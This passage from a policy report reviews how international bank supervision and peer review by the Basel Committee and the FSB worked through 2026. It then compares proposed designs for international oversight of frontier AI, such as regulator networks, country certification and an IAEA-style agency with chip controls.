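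A host supervisor should set its conditions when a foreign firm arrives or reaches a fixed size. Britain did this with Silicon Valley Bank's branch, and the subsidiary was in place seven months before the parent bank failed. With Icesave, the FSA did not insist on conditions until the bank was too weak to meet them.

A local company also needs to be able to run for a while without its parent. Lehman's London firm had a licence and capital, but others controlled its cash and some of its systems. A local subsidiary of an AI developer would be in the same position if it sold access to a model that ran only on the parent's servers. The host regulator could fine the subsidiary because it was a separate company, but could not keep the service running or change how it worked.

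Host regulators should have a say in which of them the home regulator must warn. The global colleges of 2009 drew their members from countries that mattered to the stability of the group. This criterion leaves out a small country where the local subsidiary is a minor part of the group but a large part of the market. Under the Basel Committee's current guidelines, home and host regulators should discuss how important a subsidiary is locally, since the home regulator may not know. Once a firm is in trouble, the warning should cover every option the home government is seriously considering, including any that would replace the agreed plan.

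Finally, each government needs to name one authority to lead its side. The British regulator spent months pressing Landsbanki to move Icesave, while several Icelandic authorities that also wanted this waited for one another to act.

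## 2009 to 2026: Peer review by the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

The British government and GAO proposed peer reviews after BCCI failed, but governments made them a regular practice only after the 2008 financial crisis. In a peer review, officials from other countries assess one country's rules or supervision and publish their findings. The Basel Committee checks whether its members have written its standards into their own rules. The FSB's reviews cover a wider set of financial reforms, including plans for failing banks.

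### The capital accords

Reviewers need a common standard to compare national rules with. For banks, the main standard is a series of agreements on how much capital they must hold. The first, Basel I, dates from 1988 and required capital of at least 8 percent of a bank's assets, after weighting each asset by its risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full and needed $8 of capital, while a $100 home mortgage counted as $50 and needed $4. According to the Basel Committee, almost every country with internationally active banks adopted this rule.

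Basel II, from 2004, let large banks calculate many of the risk weights with their own models. Basel III followed the 2008 crisis, mainly in two parts. The 2010 part required more and better capital, and enough cash to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The 2017 part included an "output floor", which limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. If a bank calculates risk-weighted assets of 50 with its own models and 100 with the standard formulas, it must count at least 72.5. With a capital requirement of 8 percent, it needs capital of 5.8 instead of 4.

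The accords are soft law, although members agree under the committee's charter to apply them in full to their internationally active banks.

### What the Financial Stability Board is

The Group of Twenty (G20) set up the FSB in April 2009 as the successor to the weaker Financial Stability Forum. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries, Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland, as well as international bodies such as the Basel Committee. The FSB can therefore take up subjects that fall between the remits of specialist regulators, such as investment funds, crypto-assets and, more recently, the financial risks of frontier AI.

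The FSB has no legal power over its members, and no court can make a government carry out its recommendations. Members adopt the recommendations by consensus, and each then decides when and how to carry them out. The FSB's influence comes largely from the G20, whose leaders endorse the main reforms as political promises and expect regular reports on which countries have kept them. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) counts 27 mentions of Basel III in G20 statements between 2009 and 2024. In most of them, the leaders welcomed progress or urged countries to finish implementing the reforms.

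### How an FSB review works

FSB members agree to peer review as a condition of membership. The FSB's handbook (2017) describes two kinds of review. A thematic review examines how all members apply one standard, and the FSB plans one or two a year. A country review examines a few topics in one jurisdiction. The FSB plans about three of these a year, so each member has one roughly every eight years.

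A committee of FSB members chooses what to review and submits its plan to the full membership every year. For a country review, the committee usually starts from weaknesses that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have found in their assessments of the country's financial system. The FSB's staff consult the country on the scope, but the committee makes the final decision. If a single specialist body is responsible for a standard and has a good review system, that body normally does the reviews, which is why the Basel Committee reviews the capital rules.

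The committee then appoints a small team of experts from other members to collect information, partly through questionnaires. This preparation takes three to five months. The team spends another two to four months discussing the evidence with the country's authorities and drafting a report. Members discuss the draft and approve a final version over the following two or three months, and the FSB publishes it. The FSB then monitors whether the country takes the steps it has agreed to.

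The FSB's recent review of the Netherlands is typical. It examined how well the Dutch financial sector could withstand cyberattacks, and advised the authorities to review their arrangements for sharing information, extend their testing and analyse the risks from outside suppliers at national level. Such advice can help a regulator that wants to improve, but it is hard to tell later whether the country has fully complied.

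The handbook also states that a country review does not analyse the whole financial system or grade the country's compliance with international standards. A country could therefore complete a review successfully while having a serious problem in an area the review did not cover.

### How the Basel Committee grades its members

The Basel Committee set up its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) in 2012. One part of the programme tracks whether each member has adopted the standards on time. The other compares the member's rules with the Basel text in detail and grades each major component, and the rules as a whole, as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

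The country under review first assesses itself in a questionnaire. Experts from other members then study its rules, question its regulators and banks, list every deviation from the Basel text, and estimate how much each one matters. For example, a bank with capital of 100 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000 under the Basel rules has a ratio of 10 percent. If a national exemption lets it count only 900 of those assets, it reports 11.1 percent with the same capital. An exemption with that effect at several large banks would be serious, but one that moved the ratio by a hundredth of a percentage point would hardly matter.

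The country can correct its rules before a cut-off date, and the grade reflects the corrections. This is probably the most effective part of the programme, because regulators who want to fix a deviation have a deadline and can tell their ministers or banks that the alternative is a published bad grade. Other members then check the team's findings before the committee publishes its report.

Neil Esho, the committee's Secretary General, described the programme's limits in a December 2025 speech, *Just get it done* (Esho, 2025). Members volunteer for review, the assessments depend on consensus, and the committee cannot force anyone to comply or impose a penalty. Esho expects the pressure to comply to come from investors, who can consider published deviations when comparing banks in different countries.

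### The grades of 2014

Between 2012 and 2016, the Basel Committee reviewed the risk-based capital rules of all its members. It reports that many members made their rules more consistent with the Basel text during the reviews. This is good evidence that peer review can change regulations, because the changes came while foreign reviewers were examining the rules.

The two largest banking jurisdictions received their grades in December 2014. The reviewers rated the United States largely compliant overall, but rated its rules on securitisation, the packaging of loans into tradable securities, materially non-compliant. One reason was that Congress had told regulators to stop relying on credit ratings, which the Basel rules used. The reviewers rated the European Union materially non-compliant overall. It received its worst component grade, non-compliant, for a capital charge called the credit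 valuation adjustment (CVA). The charge covers a bank's losses when a trading partner in a derivatives contract becomes less creditworthy. European law exempted contracts with many companies, pension funds and governments from it.

The European Union kept these exemptions. No other country shut out European banks because of the grade, and the committee had no further step to take. In both cases, legislators had made or approved the rule the reviewers criticised. Officials who attend Basel meetings can usually correct a regulation they wrote themselves, but they can only ask a parliament to change a law.

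The programme was still useful because it showed foreign regulators and investors precisely where European capital ratios might look too high. But it did not produce equal treatment, because a small country whose banks need access to foreign markets has more to lose from a bad grade than a jurisdiction that foreign banks want to enter.

### The list of non-cooperative jurisdictions

The FSB needed a different approach for countries outside its membership, which had never agreed to peer review. From 2010, it examined whether financially important jurisdictions met international standards on cooperation and information exchange. The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes this work as encouraging "global adherence" to standards on regulation and supervision. The FSB first held confidential talks with jurisdictions that fell short and was prepared to name any that refused to engage.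 In November 2011, it named Libya and Venezuela.

The threat of publication put pressure on jurisdictions because banks and regulators elsewhere could treat a listed jurisdiction's institutions with more suspicion, and FSB members could consider tougher measures. The requirement was also modest, since a jurisdiction could stay off the list by talking to the FSB and working to fix the problems, even if its rules were still inadequate.

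The two names on the list are weak evidence of its power over countries that refuse to cooperate. Libya had just been through a civil war, and neither country was a major financial centre with foreign business to protect. The list probably had its main effect on jurisdictions that chose to cooperate and so never appeared on it. A public warning from the world's main financial authorities could be very expensive for an offshore centre that depends on foreign deposits.

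### Rules on paper and conduct in banks

The argument that peer review changed more than regulations rests mainly on how much capital banks hold. Esho reports that large European banks raised their highest-quality capital from 6.5 percent of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to 13.5 percent in 2017. That extra capital could absorb losses regardless of how good the written rules were. By December 2025, every committee member had applied the first part of Basel III.

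It is much harder to say how much of the increase peer review caused. Over the same period, investors also wanted safer banks, national regulators ran stress tests, and governments did not want to pay for another rescue. Nobody can observe what the same countries would have done under Basel III without the reviews.

The second part of Basel III offers a rough comparison. The committee was already monitoring members when they agreed on these standards, and it regularly published their progress, yet many members missed the deadlines by years. The FSB found the same pattern across the G20 reforms, with countries generally having gone furthest on the measures they agreed on soon after the crisis. The FSB suggests that the memory of the crisis motivated them and that the pandemic later diverted regulators. If so, peer review helped governments carry out reforms they already wanted but could not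 make them act when they lacked the will.

The comparison is not an entirely fair test of peer review, because detailed reviews of the second part had only just begun in late 2025. For most of the delay, countries' missed deadlines were made public, but the countries received no grade. They could also avoid a bad grade by not adopting the rules, since detailed reviews examine rules already adopted.

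The bank failures of 2023 exposed a different weakness, which is that a country can earn a good grade for the rules on its largest banks and then loosen the rules for the next tier down. The committee had reviewed American capital rules in 2014 and finished its reviews of members' liquidity rules in 2017. In 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed its requirements for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size, and the bank was not subject to the Basel liquidity rule when it failed. In an opinion article, *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, Appel (2026) blames decisions by the Federal Reserve's board for the conditions that led to the failure. The order of events supports part of that argument.

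The rescue of Credit Suisse raises more doubt about the standards themselves, because Switzerland had received a good grade and the bank met its capital requirements until the week it was rescued. The Basel reviews did not judge whether supervisors questioned managers firmly or acted early enough. Esho says such supervision requires, among other things, skilled staff, legal protection, and senior officials who will back a difficult decision to intervene. Reviewers can learn little about these from the text of a regulation.

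The FSB credits the parts of Basel III in force during the 2023 failures with preventing a more severe crisis, and higher capital across the banking system makes this plausible. But the FSB and the Basel Committee were judging their own work. Randal Quarles, who led the FSB's 2025 review, held no office there at the time but had once been its chairman, and the four officials who worked with him came from the FSB's own membership. They reported a worrying trend of delayed or stalled reform despite the active monitoring programme, and wrote: "We should ask ourselves why." Given their ties to the FSB, this criticism deserves more weight than their praise.

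### Delay over the last Basel III rules

Because of the pandemic, the committee gave its members an extra year, until January 2023, to start applying the last Basel III rules. Several large members had still not done so by the end of September 2025. The FSB identified the following gaps, where "market risk" means the risk of losses on a bank's trading.

| Jurisdiction | What was outstanding |
|---|---|
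| United States | No final rules; a 2023 proposal had failed to win public acceptance, and there was no new timetable |
| Britain | Rules due to start at the beginning of 2027 |
| European Union | Market-risk rules final but delayed |
| Brazil | Market-risk rules delayed; no steps on CVA |
| Argentina and Australia | No steps on market risk or CVA |
| India | No steps on CVA or the standard formula for credit risk; market-risk rules still in draft |
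| Mexico | No draft rules on the output floor, CVA or banks' own models of credit risk |
| Türkiye | Several sets of rules still in draft, including the output floor; no steps on CVA |

Esho took a more hopeful view of much the same evidence, saying that rumours of the death of global cooperation were "at least somewhat exaggerated". More than 80 percent of the committee's member jurisdictions had the new rules on credit risk and operational risk (losses from events such as fraud or computer failure) in force. The rules on market risk and credit valuation adjustment (CVA) were further behind, but they typically concern only about 5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets.

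The 80 percent figure counts jurisdictions, and the missing ones included the United States and Britain. The FSB notes that some of the gaps look material when measured by the size of each country's banks. Delay by a large member also gives others a reason to wait. When Britain postponed its rules, its regulator said it wanted to see what the United States would do, and the European Union delayed its market-risk rules out of similar concern for its banks' competitiveness.

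Banks' warnings about the cost of the final rules proved a poor reason for delay. In 2017, the median estimate among a group of 29 large international banks was that the rules would raise their minimum capital by about 8 percent, and some banks expected increases of 20 to 50 percent. By the end of 2024, the median was roughly zero and the extreme estimates had disappeared. Esho suspects that some banks had changed their business and others had exaggerated. Reviewers should expect the same problem in any industry where regulators rely on firms to estimate the cost of a rule.

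### Howard Davies on the Basel consensus

In 2025 the committee's members, including the Americans, repeated that they expected to apply Basel III in full. In *The Basel consensus is cracking*, Howard Davies (2025), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that this apparent unity hid real divisions. He cites British and EU politicians' increasing interest in competitiveness and growth, but his main evidence comes from the United States.

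Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, planned to cut supervisory staff by 30 percent, scale back enforcement and exempt many small banks from the Basel framework. Her predecessor, Michael Barr, publicly objected that the Federal Reserve was also softening its ratings of banks, which would make the banks look healthier than they were. Another governor, Stephen Miran, questioned the extra capital requirement for the largest global banks, which was central to the reforms after 2008.

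Davies accepts that regulators are good at presenting departures from international standards as minor variations. In his view, they have usually done this for temporary exceptions, while the new American policy would deliberately move in the opposite direction. He does not claim to know whether the final American rules would be incompatible with Basel III.

The Basel programme would have difficulty detecting some of Bowman's changes. The standards that members promised to apply cover only internationally active banks, so exempting small local banks need not breach them. Cutting the number of supervisors changes no capital rule, but it may leave fewer people to check whether banks obey the rules.

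Davies also describes a possible penalty stronger than a bad grade. Klaas Knot, then chairman of the FSB, had warned that if Basel III unravelled, countries might stop accepting one another's regulation as equivalent to their own. Host regulators would then, in effect, stop relying on American supervision, and American banks could lose some of their access to foreign markets. The threat is believable only if host countries are willing to accept retaliation and the loss of foreign banks' services.

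### The 2026 review of public backstops

The FSB published a more demanding peer review on 9 October 2026. It examined public backstops, which provide temporary cash to a large failing bank when private money is not enough. A bank may still be unable to borrow for several days after its bondholders have absorbed its losses, because lenders do not yet trust it. A public fund or central bank can lend to it during that time and later recover any loss from the banking industry.

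The FSB's 2011 standard on failing banks covers public backstop funding, and a set of guiding principles explains what a good backstop needs. The FSB's *Thematic peer review on public sector backstop funding mechanisms* (2026), a plan published in February, said that reviewers would examine whether each backstop was credible, was a last resort, and protected taxpayers. They would also consider moral hazard, the danger that banks take more risks because they expect public help. The FSB invited public comments until the end of March.

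In the Financial Stability Board's assessment of bank crisis resolution, only the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong, out of 19 jurisdictions, complied fully, according to Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026). Mainland China was materially non-compliant overall, though largely compliant on recovering public losses. Its deposit insurance fund and financial stability fund had not reached their target sizes, and the central bank had not finished the practical arrangements for lending to the insurance fund. The European Union also received a failing grade, according to Wood's *Q&A* (2026).

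About half of the FSB's members had material shortcomings, and fewer than half had a clearly defined mechanism that could supply enough cash in time, according to *Большинство стран G20 потенциально не готовы к банковскому кризису* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. These results are poor for a standard that members had agreed on fifteen years earlier, but they are useful because the reviewers looked at both the size of funds and whether officials could deliver the money. A law that lets a central bank lend to a deposit insurer is of little help on the weekend a bank fails if the two have never worked out how to make the loan.

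The United States did well in this review, although it had been among the slowest to adopt the last capital rules. A country's record on one standard is therefore a poor guide to its record on another. A regulator deciding whether to rely on a foreign counterpart needs the grade for the specific task.

The FSB has also begun to look at how it writes its standards. Its second report on implementation, listed in the FSB's *Reports to the G20* as a 2026 publication, considers how better policy-making could help countries carry out what they agree. This is a sensible addition to peer review, since a standard that takes most members fifteen years to meet may have been too vague or ambitious.

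### When peer review has worked

Peer review has had its clearest effect when reviewers could measure deviations from a detailed text and gave the country time to correct them before publishing a grade. The Basel reviews of 2012 to 2016 met these conditions. Regulators also need the power to make the corrections themselves. If the deviation is in a statute, reviewers have to persuade legislators, who may have chosen the deviation deliberately.

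Someone outside the review must also be ready to act on a bad result. Investors can demand more capital from a bank, and a host regulator can refuse to rely on the home regulator or attach conditions to the bank's licence. Small financial centres have reason to fear these responses, but the threat has been much weaker for the largest members, and a poor grade has sometimes changed nothing.

Reviewers need to examine practice as well as law, and to review a country again when it changes its rules. For banks, examining practice means checking whether a fund holds enough money and whether supervisors have the staff and support to intervene. For AI, a review that compared only statutes could give the top rating to a regulator that has strong powers to inspect models but no staff qualified to use them.

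## 2023 to 2025: Designs for international AI oversight

In January 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, chair of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain, suggested that governments could apply the committee's experience to AI. He found it remarkable that bank regulators still coordinated so closely when officials in other fields did not. He told the Financial Times that without a coordinated response, AI could "change the course of history not necessarily for the good" (Prakash, 2024, *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*).

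Hernández de Cos asked for less in his later speeches. *Managing AI in banking* (Hernández de Cos, 2024), a speech from April 2024, concerns banks' own use of AI, which he thought could amplify a future crisis unless supervisors worked together. By September 2026 he was head of the Bank for International Settlements. In *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (Hernández de Cos, 2026), he asked central banks to learn from one another about AI's economic effects, but did not propose a body to oversee the technology.

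Researchers and AI companies began making more detailed plans in 2023. Their proposals and the arrangements that bank regulators already use provide four main designs.

| Design | Who sets standards | Who inspects | Who can stop a system | Why a country would join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home regulator with a college of hosts | The home country, ideally following common standards | The home regulator | The home regulator; each host only in its own market | Hosts get findings without paying for their own inspections |
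| Network with peer review | National regulators, by consensus | Each national regulator, whose work foreign officials review | Each country under its own law | Shared expertise, and fear of a bad review |
| Certification of countries | An international organisation, with national regulators | National regulators, whom the organisation audits | National regulators; other members can block trade | Access to members' markets and chips |
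| International inspection agency | The agency, building on national rules | The agency, alongside national regulators | National regulators; chip exporters can cut off supplies | Access to advanced chips and a share of AI's benefits |

### What the designers took from finance

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collects lessons for AI from aviation, nuclear power, physics, climate science and finance. Christina Parajon Skinner's chapter on finance covers the Basel Committee, the FSB and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

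In Skinner's account, these bodies have four purposes. They agree on basic standards so that risky business cannot move to a laxer country, and they pool information that no single regulator has on its own. They also build working relationships for use in a crisis, and they publish reviews to put pressure on countries that fall behind. All four are clearly useful for AI oversight. But good working relationships between the Belgian and Dutch regulators of Fortis did not stop their governments from splitting the bank.

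The FATF's reviews go further than the Basel Committee's, which mainly compare texts. One part of a FATF review examines a country's laws. In the other, a team visits the country, and officials must produce evidence that the measures work. Reviewers could similarly ask an AI regulator how many models its staff had tested and what they did about the bad results.

Skinner adds that the FATF has had more trouble than the Basel Committee in getting countries to comply. Large international banks have their headquarters in relatively few countries, but criminals can launder money almost anywhere, including in countries with little ability or desire to stop them. The leading AI developers are also based in a few countries, so a standard for training frontier models might spread the way Basel's capital rules did. Rules on how people use the models would face the same difficulty as the FATF's in getting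 countries to comply.

The Basel Committee also had advantages that AI regulators lack. Its founders came from a small group of countries with most of the world's banking capital, had recently seen Herstatt fail, and broadly agreed on what a banking crisis was. American officials later pushed hard for common capital rules, partly because they feared Japanese banks could undercut others by holding less capital. AI experts still disagree about how serious the largest risks are, which would make it hard to write a detailed standard against them.

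Microsoft has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells AI and the computing power to run it, and complying with a single international standard would cost it less than complying with dozens of national ones. Staff of Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also helped write some of the academic proposals. They have technical knowledge that few outsiders have, but their involvement is a reason to look closely at who would inspect the companies.

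### A home regulator with a college of hosts

The arrangement bank regulators use for a multinational bank could work for an AI developer. The home regulator would examine the developer's most capable models and report to a college of host regulators. The hosts would question the findings, then either rely on them or set conditions for their own markets.

Microsoft proposes that a developer training a highly capable model notify its home government and describe the risks it has assessed. Cloud-computing companies would help check this by reporting customers who use very large amounts of computing power, much as banks must report suspicious customers. Home governments would then tell one another, in general terms, where such models were being developed. Microsoft also points to mutual recognition agreements, under which a product certified in one country can be sold in the others. The European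 Union has such agreements for machinery, medical devices and marine equipment.

The best argument for leaving inspection to the home regulator is that it protects developers' secrets. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, expect that checking an advanced model properly will require deep access to how its developer built it. An inspector might learn details of algorithms, training data and settings that would be very valuable to rivals. Developers and their governments are more likely to allow that access if the inspector works for their own country. The domestic agency acts as a "firewall", passing on its conclusions but not the secrets behind them.

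That firewall also hides how good the inspection is. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared outside inspection to a lift company's regular checks, which people trust more than a sign saying that the building's owner has checked the lift. BCCI's home regulator could not supervise the bank properly, and a more capable home regulator may not want to inspect thoroughly if most of the harm would fall abroad.

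One partial answer is for host regulators to examine the home regulator instead of the developer. Aviation already has a check of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to international standards, and if a government falls short, the FAA can stop its airlines from operating in the United States. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, combines reliance with a similar check. Countries in its system may not repeat one another's product tests, but the testing bodies review each other.

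The comparison with the FAA works less well when the host is the weaker party. The United States can easily do without a small country's airlines. But Hernández de Cos says the largest and broadest AI companies are mainly in the United States and China, so most hosts would be judging a much more powerful government. A host that refused to rely on American inspections would have to test the models itself or stop its own businesses from using them.

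### A network of regulators that review one another

In a network, no country would lead. Regulators would agree on standards together, apply them at home and let foreign colleagues examine the results, as members of the Basel Committee and the FSB do.

Microsoft proposed building this network from AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test the most capable models. Britain and the United States set up the first two in late 2023. The institutes would agree on how to test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and on what safeguards a developer needs. Their experts would work together continuously and meet formally once or twice a year, if possible at the international AI summits that began in Britain.

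Setting common thresholds would be an early task. In 2024, American reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the EU AI Act set its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have had extra duties in Europe but no duty to report in the United States. A shared threshold would remove this difference, although the amount of computing is only a rough guide to a model's abilities. Microsoft expects direct tests of dangerous abilities to supplement or replace this measure.

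A network's main advantage is that officials can start one without a treaty. The Basel Committee, the FSB and the FATF all began as agreements among governments or their regulators, and they could change their work as new risks appeared. Skinner considers such bodies more agile and adaptable than formal institutions. Speed matters for AI because a treaty that took five years to negotiate might regulate models no longer in use.

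Her most serious objection is that the same informality lets unelected officials negotiate standards that often end up in national law, although no legislature authorised the negotiations. The public can rarely find out who sat in the working groups or what interests they had, which makes it easier for an industry to capture the process. The danger is probably greater with AI, because most of the people who know how to write technical standards for AI work for a few companies.

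Defenders can reply that these standards are soft law, which each country adopts only through its usual procedures. In the United States, a regulator must publish a draft rule and consider the public's comments before finalizing it. Skinner also allows that a realist might prefer any coordination to none, but she thinks the system cannot go far beyond what voters and legislators will accept.

The reply is legally sound, but the last Basel III rules stalled in the United States after going through this process. A network that gives national publics a real say will therefore have members that adopt the standards late or not at all, which peer reviewers can report but not change.

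### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues wanted countries to face stronger pressure than a bad review, so they proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Its members would restrict trade with countries that failed certification. The plan covers only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Companies were doing most of the leading work in 2023, and Trager and colleagues judged arms control too slow and difficult to wait for.

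Their closest model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. ICAO audits how well each government supervises aviation and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The audits have consequences because national authorities such as the FAA decide which airlines may fly into their countries. Similarly, China recognises a foreign pilot's licence only if the licensing rules meet ICAO's minimum standards.

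For AI, the process would have five steps.

1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up their own regulators and help other countries to do the same.
2. A group of these countries founds the organisation, which works with national regulators on minimum standards.
3. The organisation audits each country. It checks whether the standards are in national law and whether the regulator is able to enforce them.
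4. Certified countries refuse to import products if any AI in the supply chain comes from an uncertified country. They can also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to such countries.
5. After a transition period, a country can keep its certificate only if its own law contains these trade restrictions.

Under the proposal, the standards might require a country to license the development and release of large models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Before training began, a developer would tell its regulator what data and hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside body would then assess the risks. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips could not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer, and would have to report when a customer was training a frontier model.

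The suggested threshold for a large model was 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the later American threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twenty times that amount. The proposal gave the number only as an example, for regulators to adjust as methods improved.

A country too small to build a capable regulator could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf, while keeping the power to punish them. The governing board would include countries with and without frontier developers, as well as technical experts and civil society. Some seats might go to the countries with the most advanced AI at the time, following the example of the IAEA, which reserves ten board seats for leaders in nuclear technology.

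### Why the trade restrictions might hold, or collapse

The last and most original step in the certification plan requires countries to enforce its trade restrictions in order to stay certified. Countries often fail to enforce international agreements because each hopes that others will bear the cost. Suppose country A earns 60 a year from selling AI products to certified countries and saves 5 a year by buying AI services from country D, which has lost its certificate. If the trade restrictions are voluntary, A gains 5 by ignoring them. Other members have the same incentive, so D faces little pressure. If A must enforce the restrictions to stay certified, it still saves 5 by ignoring them but risks losing the 60 it earns from certified countries.

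The best argument for the design is that it makes enforcement the default. Members would have to organise to avoid punishing D, whereas under most agreements they have to organise to punish it.

The result changes if D is a very large market. If A's trade with D were worth 90, A would be better off giving up its certificate than enforcing the restrictions. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade in which the agreement loses its mandatory restrictions or collapses. The United States is a huge market and home to many leading developers, so an organisation that refused to certify it might lose most of its members.

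The proposal would reduce this risk by giving leading countries influence on the board, and possibly by starting with a small group of like-minded countries. That may persuade a leading country to join, but it does not specify what the other members should do if that country later fails an audit. The banking record is discouraging, since no country shut out European banks after the European Union's bad grade in 2014.

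Customs officers would also struggle to recognise the banned goods, because a car part designed with an uncertified model looks the same as any other. Timber has a similar problem, which the Forest Stewardship Council addresses by certifying every company that handles the wood, from the forest to the shop. Doing this for AI would mean following a model through every business that used it. The authors accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

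Secrecy is a problem even though foreign inspectors do not inspect the leading developers. Suppose a company finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power. The organisation should then cut its threshold by a factor of ten, but it can do so only if someone tells it about the discovery. A government could recommend the lower threshold without explaining why, but other members might suspect a trick. The IAEA eased a similar problem after the 1991 Gulf War by letting only a few staff see foreign intelligence and by punishing leaks. According to the paper, such measures would help but would not solve the problem.

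The paper cites results from other fields to support its case. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO began, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had risen many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. The aviation figures are weak evidence for audits, because aircraft and navigation also improved. The FATF figures are better evidence that countries change their laws to keep access to foreign markets. But the paper notes that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so it is unclear how much crime the new laws prevented.

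### An international agency with its own inspectors

Inspectors who work for all the member countries would remove the need to trust a home regulator. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to monitor compliance. In the least intrusive, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. International auditors might instead examine national regulators. In the most intrusive, inspectors would look for large data centres and enter them.

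An Advanced AI Governance Organization, one of four institutions that Ho and colleagues consider, could take on all of these tasks. The other three would build scientific consensus on AI's risks, spread access to the technology, and bring researchers together to make it safer. Ho and colleagues do not settle on how intrusive the monitoring should be, and they warn that countries will find it harder to agree on stricter forms.

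*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops the intrusive option in more detail, also with four institutions. National regulators would control the largest training runs. An International AI Agency would set common safeguards and check compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that did not comply. A joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies would build frontier models.

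The agency would grow slowly out of national work. Safety institutes would test models and agree on good practice, and governments would turn that practice into safeguards at the AI summits. Monitoring would begin with document checks, such as whether a company had the security measures its published policy required. Later the agency might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. Visits to data centres would come last, mainly to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

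The plan relies on controlling the supply of advanced AI chips. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or friendly countries, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not stockpile them and then leave. The controls would affect only about one in 400,000 computer chips. Belfield also considers chips that slow down or stop unless an outside party keeps renewing a digital certificate. This would let someone abroad switch off hardware directly, and governments would be reluctant to give a rival that power.

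Belfield answers three objections to an IAEA for AI. The first is that governments do not agree on the danger as they did with nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that the main governments already see a possible threat to national security, and that testing will produce better evidence. The second is that inspectors cannot count software as they count uranium. That is true of a finished model, but training one takes huge buildings and a great deal of electricity. The third is that the IAEA itself is a failure, but Belfield points to its widely accepted safeguards and its record of detecting violations.

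A harder objection is that the leading countries would refuse to admit the inspectors. Trager and colleagues observe that IAEA inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify declarations only from countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would most need to inspect the countries with the most advanced technology, which have the most secrets to lose. Commercial interests can also block inspections. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

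Belfield proposes limiting what inspectors can see and moving gradually. They might examine only randomly chosen racks in the largest data centres. The IAEA did not agree on its model for inspections until thirteen years after its founding. Restricting access is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it limits what the agency can learn. An inspector who knows only whether the chips are busy may find a hidden training run, but cannot tell whether the resulting model is safe. National institutes would still have to test it, so other countries would again depend on the home regulator.

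The design also assumes that dangerous models will continue to need very large data centres. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a leading training run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 and as much power as a city of a million people. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost 100 million dollars to train would cost 1 million four years later. Both trends can continue at once, so inspectors could watch the few sites that train the most advanced models while dangerous abilities that once required such sites spread to data centres too small to be on their list.

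Membership is the remaining difficulty. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, partly because of fears of espionage. A smaller group could start sooner, but Ho and colleagues warn that it may find it harder to recruit other countries later. Countries outside the group might also see the chip agreement as a way for a few powers to keep a technology for themselves, a long-standing complaint about the nuclear treaty. Belfield replies that American chip controls already exclude some countries, and that the agreement would at least give them a way to regain access.

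### What governments have taken up

Governments have adopted more of the network design than of any other. The American and British AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to share information and carry out at least one joint test. That year the United States, Britain, eight other countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of institutes, which first met in November. Joint tests of models are useful, but they do not examine the regulators, as a peer review would.

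Computing thresholds have had mixed success. The European Union still uses one to decide which general-purpose models receive extra scrutiny. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that created the American reporting duty, and the review that the US government created in 2026 is voluntary.

The United States introduced broad controls on trade in advanced chips in October 2022, before any of these proposals, and several allies later joined in. The controls are mainly meant to hold back rivals, especially China. A country cannot earn access simply by regulating AI well, as it could under the plans for certification or a chip agreement.

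Governments have also tried several times since 2024 to build some form of international body for AI. Trager and colleagues had hoped countries would agree on the structure of a certification system within six months of the first AI summit in November 2023. They pointed out that 52 governments negotiated the treaty that created ICAO in about a month in 1944. The Basel Committee, which had no treaty to negotiate, issued its first capital standard fourteen years after its founding.

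## 2023 to 2026: How the EU and the United States divide AI oversight among agencies

No international body can give orders to AI developers, so national and European agencies supervise them. The European Union (EU) has the most developed division of this work between countries. Its closest match to the home and host supervision of banks is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that predates today's chatbots. Regulators have used it against AI companies since 2023.

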